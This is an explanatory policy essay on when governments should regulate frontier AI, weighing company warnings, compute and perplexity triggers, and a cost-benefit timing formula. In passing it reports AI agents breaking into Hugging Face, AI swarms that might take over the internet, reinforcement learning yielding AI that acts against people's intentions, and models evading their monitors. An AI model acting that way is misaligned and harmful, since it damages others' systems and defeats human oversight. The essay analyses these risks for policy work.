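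The harm a rule would do depends on what it delays and for how long. A single 90-day test would take up 2.5 to 5 per cent of the five to ten years Amodei mentions. Repeating the test for every new model would take longer, but a test for hacking ability need not hold up a program that only designs drugs. Some of the promised benefits also depend on safety, since people are unlikely to accept medical advice from a system they do not trust. Amodei wants to slow down despite his hopes for medicine, so a person can believe in the benefits without rejecting every rule. An objection deserves weight when the speaker names the product, the length of the delay and the people who would go without.

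### Should officials believe a company that warns about itself?

A company that warns about its own product invites regulation, but it also advertises the product's power. Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, calls building a technology it considers potentially very dangerous "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be among the leaders. On that reasoning, Anthropic's warnings also help to justify its work, because the more dangerous AI is, the more important it becomes for Anthropic to succeed.

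Nanotechnology had a milder version of this. Nordmann and Rip observed that the field's most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical discussion of their predictions, and that ethicists who joined the discussion made the technology seem more powerful. A warning can therefore be sincere and true while also being useful to the speaker, so an official cannot determine whether it is true by guessing at the speaker's motive.

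When Anthropic proposed compulsory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance and of using fear as marketing. Sacks has repeatedly made the first accusation because he thinks only large laboratories could afford the tests.

Much of this dispute depends on where the law sets its threshold, which is usually measured by the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Sacks objects that the leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold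 Could Raise Costs* (2026). By that figure, the proposed threshold is about 1 per cent of the computation used to train the leading models.

He is right that a fixed computing threshold will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. The conditions on revenue and research spending resolve most of this objection, because a start-up with little money would stay exempt however much computing it used. A successful start-up could eventually exceed those limits, but by then it could afford the tests. His objection would be much stronger against a bill that relied on computing power alone.

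In October, Sacks also conceded that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). This makes his charge of capture easier to test, because Congress could limit the bill to the largest developers and see whether Anthropic still supported it. If Anthropic withdrew its support, Sacks would look right, though the company might have an honest reason, since smaller models can be dangerous too. Sacks is a venture capitalist with interests of his own, so officials should judge his argument the same way as Anthropic's.

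Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks, like Treasury Secretary Bessent, argues that the laboratories can slow down without Washington's permission. Slowing down together is harder, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Each laboratory could still do more alone than it has done, and a company's warning is more believable when the company visibly gives something up.

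Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks Amodei should not set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

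Karpf's best evidence is about the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies, much like the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them to apply for those employees' jobs. If evaluators earn the same, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

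He is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as writing in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." METR's reports on Anthropic suggest that evaluators who depend on a company's permission can still say unwelcome things, although they cannot make the company show them everything.

A legal duty would not fully answer Karpf either. American law already required companies like Enron to have independent auditors, but Enron chose and paid its own. A law that required AI companies to hire evaluators but let the companies choose them could have the same weakness.

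Karpf's argument is about who should make the decisions, and it does not weaken the evidence of danger. Even if Amodei gains from mentioning that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the break-in happened. Officials can therefore investigate a company's warning and still have people outside the company write the rule. They should look most carefully at proposed requirements that the company already meets, because those would mainly burden its rivals.

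The government could also employ the evaluators itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that only about five leading laboratories exist, so government assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch. But it warns that the agency would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release. Under the framework it reviewed, a company could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the testing deadline.

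## When should a rule start if the arrival date is uncertain?

A government does not need to know when AGI will arrive to decide when to start work on a rule. It can compare starting now with starting a year later. If the lead time is L years, work that begins now produces a rule in L years, and work that begins next year produces one in L + 1 years. The delay leaves one year uncovered, and that year is L years away. The government should start now if

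q × e × H > c + d

where:

- q is the chance that the harm happens in that year
- e is the share of the harm that the rule would prevent
- H is the size of the harm
- c is the cost of having the rule a year earlier
- d is the cost of writing it with a year's less knowledge

The left side is the average damage a delay would allow, and the right side is what the delay would save. A government that decides to wait can repeat the comparison next year.

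### Two rules and two forecasters

Suppose the harm is a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. Amodei thinks a swarm of AI agents that took over the internet could do hundreds of billions. The other numbers here are only illustrations.

| | Disclosure rule | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm prevented (e) | 5% | 30% |
| Cost of starting now (c + d) | $0.1 billion | $3 billion |
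| Start now if q is above | 2% | 10% |
| Damage prevented in the year if q = 40% | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Damage prevented in the year if q = 5% | $0.25 billion | $1.5 billion |

Someone who believes the laboratories' dates might put q at 40 per cent, and a sceptic might put it at 5 per cent. Both should want work on the disclosure rule to start now, because even the sceptic expects it to prevent more than it costs. Only the believer should also want work to start now on a rule requiring approval before release.

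q is the chance of the harm, not the chance of AGI. The believer may think there is an 80 per cent chance that AI capable of the attack will exist that year, and a 50 per cent chance that the attack then happens. Someone who accepts the same dates but trusts the companies' safeguards could put q at 5 per cent, as the sceptic does.

The size of the harm can matter as much as the date. If the attack would do $300 billion of damage, the threshold for requiring approval before release falls to 3.3 per cent, and the sceptic should support that rule too.

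### A slow government has to decide earlier

Lead time determines which year's risk is relevant. For a decision made in December 2026, the relevant year starts in December 2027 if the lead time is one year, and in December 2030 if it is four years.

Suppose the sceptic thinks the chance of the attack is 1 per cent one year from now and 5 per cent four years from now. If the disclosure rule takes one year to put in force, the sceptic can wait, because 1 per cent is below the 2 per cent threshold. If it takes four years, the sceptic should start now. A slow government therefore has to act on a longer-range forecast, which is usually less accurate. If it waits until the risk for the current year passes the threshold, its rule will take effect four years late.

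For a believer who expects the attack in 2028, a rule with a four-year lead time would come too late even if work started today. Only a faster rule or a power the government already holds could help in time. Actual lead times for AI laws have ranged from about one year to more than seven, so a government may gain more by shortening its procedures than by improving its forecasts.

### The value of waiting

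Economists who study pollution have worked on a similar problem. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that officials with perfect knowledge could choose the policy with the largest net benefit. Real officials are unsure how much damage pollution will do, what a policy will cost and how to weigh distant years against near ones. Waiting may settle some of these questions, so the ability to wait has value.

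*Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* models two irreversible losses that affect when to regulate. Regulating later can spare companies compliance spending they could not recover if the danger turned out to be small, but it also risks permanent environmental damage.

Suppose a rule would make companies spend $10 billion on equipment they could not resell. There is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule would prevent $24 billion of damage. A study will show in a year whether the danger is real. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 24 − 10 = $2 billion on average.

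A government that waits spends the $10 billion only if the study confirms the danger. If $2 billion of the preventable damage would happen during that year, waiting is worth 0.5 × (22 − 10) = $6 billion, so waiting is better. If $12 billion of it would happen, waiting is worth only 0.5 × (12 − 10) = $1 billion, so acting is better.

In the timing formula, d includes the value of waiting, which is large when officials will learn something decisive in the next year. Officials are learning about AI quickly, which makes d large, but AI's abilities are also growing quickly, which may make q large.

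In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study how fast society should adopt a technology such as generative AI while still learning about its risks. In their model, adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. The published abstract adds that faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Roughly, a more powerful technology can do more harm if it goes wrong, so it is more valuable to learn about the risks first.

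This weakens the common argument that the greater AI's potential benefits, the less governments should slow it down. But the result depends on a model's assumption that damage grows along with productivity. That assumption seems reasonable for hacking, where defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws, but it is less obvious for a system that only designs drugs.

### What the formula leaves out

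Putting a dollar figure on H implies that money could repair the damage. A country can recover from a $100 billion loss, but if it lost control of AI systems, it might never regain it. No dollar figure fits that harm well, and an infinite one would justify any rule, whatever it cost. Before using H in a calculation, officials should therefore ask whether the harm can be undone.

Bad rules can be hard to undo too. The formula compares two starting dates one year apart, but a badly written rule may last for decades, as the American chemicals law did. An estimate of d has to include those later years.

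Multiplying the average q by the average H can also mislead, because errors in the two estimates tend to go together. Suppose there is an equal chance that AI is fairly safe, with q at 2 per cent and H at $20 billion, or very dangerous, with q at 38 per cent and H at $180 billion. The averages are 20 per cent and $100 billion, which multiply to $20 billion, but the true average damage is $34.4 billion because the higher chance goes with the larger harm.

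The error can also go the other way if the rule works worst against the most dangerous systems. Suppose it prevents half the damage in the mild case and a tenth in the dangerous one, for an average of 30 per cent. Multiplying the three averages gives $6 billion of prevented damage, but the true figure is about $3.5 billion. Asking more forecasters will not fix this if they all rely on the same evidence, as many did after METR's study of Anthropic.

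### Designs that make it cheaper to start early

A government can reduce the downsides of acting early by hiring people who understand AI and building the means to test it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue for doing this on a large scale. Their case for building this capacity now assumes only that transformative AI might arrive, and it is meant to hold for optimists and pessimists alike.

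The formula supports building expertise, because trained staff can shorten the lead time of many later rules. If a testing agency cut the lead time for approval before release from four years to two, the government could watch AI develop for two more years before committing to a rule. The agency would also be useful if AGI never arrived, since AI models can already break into computers. But expertise doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, and legislators could use the work of building it as another excuse to postpone a law.

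Lawmakers can stage a law's duties by applying the formula to each one separately. Disclosure can start almost at once, testing can follow when reliable tests exist, and approval can wait for stronger evidence. Amodei lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced AI. These could work as stages, though he does not present them that way. Risk assessments could come first because several companies already publish them, while a speed limit would have to wait until people agree on how to measure speed.

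Whether later stages start by default matters as much as their order. Opponents have to win a vote to stop a stage that begins automatically, whereas supporters have to win one to start a stage that needs a new law, and the lead time then starts again. Lawmakers can still postpone an automatic start, as Europe did with its duties for high-risk AI six days before the first of them were due.

An expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule. In the example of approval before release, suppose c is $1 billion and d is $2 billion. The $2 billion comes from a one-in-five chance that early drafting produces a bad rule that wastes $500 million a year for 20 years. If the rule expires after three years, the possible waste falls from $10 billion to $1.5 billion, and d falls to $0.3 billion. The threshold for starting drops from 10 per cent to 4.3 per cent, so even the sceptic should agree to start.

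That calculation assumes that lawmakers will renew a good rule and drop a bad one, and they may do neither. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, although its supporters thought it was still needed. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 expiring surveillance powers permanent, despite strong objections from civil liberties groups. A company that expects a rule to expire may also avoid spending money to comply with it. An independent review before the expiry date would help by giving lawmakers fresh evidence for their vote.

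### Why triggers are hard

A trigger avoids the date problem by tying a duty to a measurable level. Lawmakers pass the law in advance, and the duty begins when a system reaches that level. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested a similar approach in May 2023, calling for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and lighter treatment of technology far below their level. OpenAI admitted that it did not know how to design a way for the public to decide on the limits.

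In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare models by perplexity. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the real text, so lower is better. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one-half, its perplexity would be 2, and if it always gave one-quarter, its perplexity would be 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

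Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and states what developers must achieve before they cross it, such as a better way to monitor a model's reasoning. He expects important new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

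A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers the measure a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Anthropic's later disclosures support this view. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The figure also casts doubt on Sacks's claim that leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, at least for Anthropic.

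But perplexity misses a large part of what makes a model capable. Companies first train a model to predict text, which they call pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he used OpenAI's own models to show the first drawback:

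| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's score for overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A perplexity trigger set just beyond GPT-4 could have missed most of that progress.

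Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could easily make its score worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. If a model gives the letter Z no chance of appearing, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training method for reasons that might be honest.

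Scores also depend on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 12 on a sentence. The one that splits the sentence into 12 tokens scores 1.0 per token, and the one that splits it into 16 scores 0.75, though they predict the sentence equally well. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit. This is fairly easy to solve, as Larsen and colleagues think a third party could test every company's models on the same text.

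The third drawback Kaplan raises is that a rule limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

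Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow AI progress. It uses 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores for overall ability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight reasoning models. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to those companies, because a company that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

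Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could improve the standard later. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods during the limit, which a company could apply all at once when it ended or a rival could steal.

The alternatives also have problems. Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar figures, including the share of AI research that AI does itself. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry people, but the company holds most of the data, and the estimates can be very imprecise. If a duty began when the pace of progress doubled, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times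 for Anthropic would allow the company and the regulator to disagree about whether it had begun, each with a defensible calculation.

A trigger also has to go off early enough to give companies time to comply. Suppose they need six months. At METR's latest doubling rate, the length of task AI can finish would roughly triple in that time, so lawmakers would have to set the trigger at about a third of the task length that worries them.

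Since every measure can fail, a law could use several as triggers and let any one of them start the duty. If two triggers each had a 70 per cent chance of working in time, and their failures were independent, there would be a 91 per cent chance that at least one worked. Their failures would not be independent if both relied on figures from the same company, so lawmakers could add a fixed date on which the duty begins even if no trigger has started it. The date would be a guess, but it would not depend on anyone's measurements.

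### The case against acting early

Some economists doubt that governments should rely much on rules written in advance. Joshua Gans, of the University of Toronto, finds that liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens, works better than advance restrictions in many situations. Courts can look at what went wrong, so lawmakers do not have to predict it. This argument is good when harms are moderate and easy to trace, but much weaker when damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, because few companies could pay that much and no payment would reverse a permanent loss.

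Early rules can also become outdated. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not reach. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the threshold could become outdated.

Amodei objects to early action because people may have no good use for the time it gains. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei writes that slowing AI "made little sense" at that time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. In the formula's terms, e was close to zero, and no value of q that anyone believed in 2023 would have justified a pause.

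He is probably right about research on deceptive models, which needs models that deceive. But governments could have used the time to hire experts and draft laws, and companies could have improved their computer security, all without stronger models. A law with a three-year lead time, started in March 2023, would have taken effect in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Lawmakers could have drafted it while training continued, though, so this is an argument for starting work on rules in 2023, not for a pause. A law drafted that early might also have relied on the 10²⁶ line.

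A pause would have had its own drawbacks. Unless it covered research as well as training, companies would have kept finding better methods and could have caught up quickly afterwards. Davidmanheim, by contrast, thinks all training should stop until developers have agreed on rules, because the risk is high and nobody knows how large it is. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that nobody knows how to produce strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that this is unlikely to change soon. If so, a complete stop could last much longer than its supporters expect.

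Amodei's dates make it risky to delay starting a law until extra time would clearly be useful. He thinks extra time would be useful now, but in September he warned of a takeover of the internet within six to 12 months, and most AI laws have taken longer than that. If he is right about the danger, a government that waited for today's evidence before starting an ordinary law would probably be too late.
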